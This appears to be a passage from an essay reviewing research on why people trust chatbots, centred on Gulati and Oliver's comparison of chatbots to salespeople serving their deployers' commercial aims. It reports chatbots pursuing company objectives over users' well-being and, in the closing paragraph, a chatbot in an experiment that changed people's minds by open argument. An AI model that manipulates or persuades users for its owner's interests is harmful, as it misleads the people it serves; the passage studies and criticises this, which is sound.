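Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople working for whoever deploys them, rather than as companions or assistants. Good salespeople listen, adapt to the customer and make her feel understood, and chatbots can imitate all of this. Gulati and Oliver argue that a chatbot's objectives come from the company and rarely match the user's well-being, and they note that OpenAI has announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT. They want companies to disclose their commercial aims and regulators to hold those companies accountable for the results.

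Gulati and Oliver separate the reasons why people trust chatbots from the standards a chatbot should meet. They think people respond to fluent language, a sense of social presence, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. None of these is among the European Commission's requirements, and meeting the requirements might even reduce trust because, as they put it, "ignorance can sustain trust". A company that was open about its chatbot would have to reveal that the answers are probabilistic and that it may reuse personal data. Admitting to errors and biases would also spoil the impression of competence.

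They did not test this claim. It fits the finding that people became less confident when a search engine's answers included "I'm not sure", though this helped them because their own answers improved. Making systems easier to interpret has had mixed effects on trust, so transparency need not always lower it. A company that measures success by how much people trust its product will still have a motive to disclose less than it should. Everett and colleagues therefore advise developers to aim for systems that are trustworthy rather than trusted, and warn policymakers not to take widespread use as a sign of public trust.

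People who compare a chatbot to a salesperson still see it in human terms, only less flatteringly, because a salesperson is an agent with motives. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, recommends "tool" instead, because warm and human-like images may lead to unwarranted trust. But a user who thinks of her chatbot as a tool may forget that its owner has interests. Thinking of it as a salesperson keeps those interests in view and gives her the kind of distrust that Viehoff wants people to have. The comparison suits a chatbot that carries advertisements better than one that a hospital runs for its patients, or a downloaded model that someone runs at home, where nothing is being sold.

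The new label may also protect people less than Gulati and Oliver hope. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot that openly argued with people changed their minds even though they saw it as biased.
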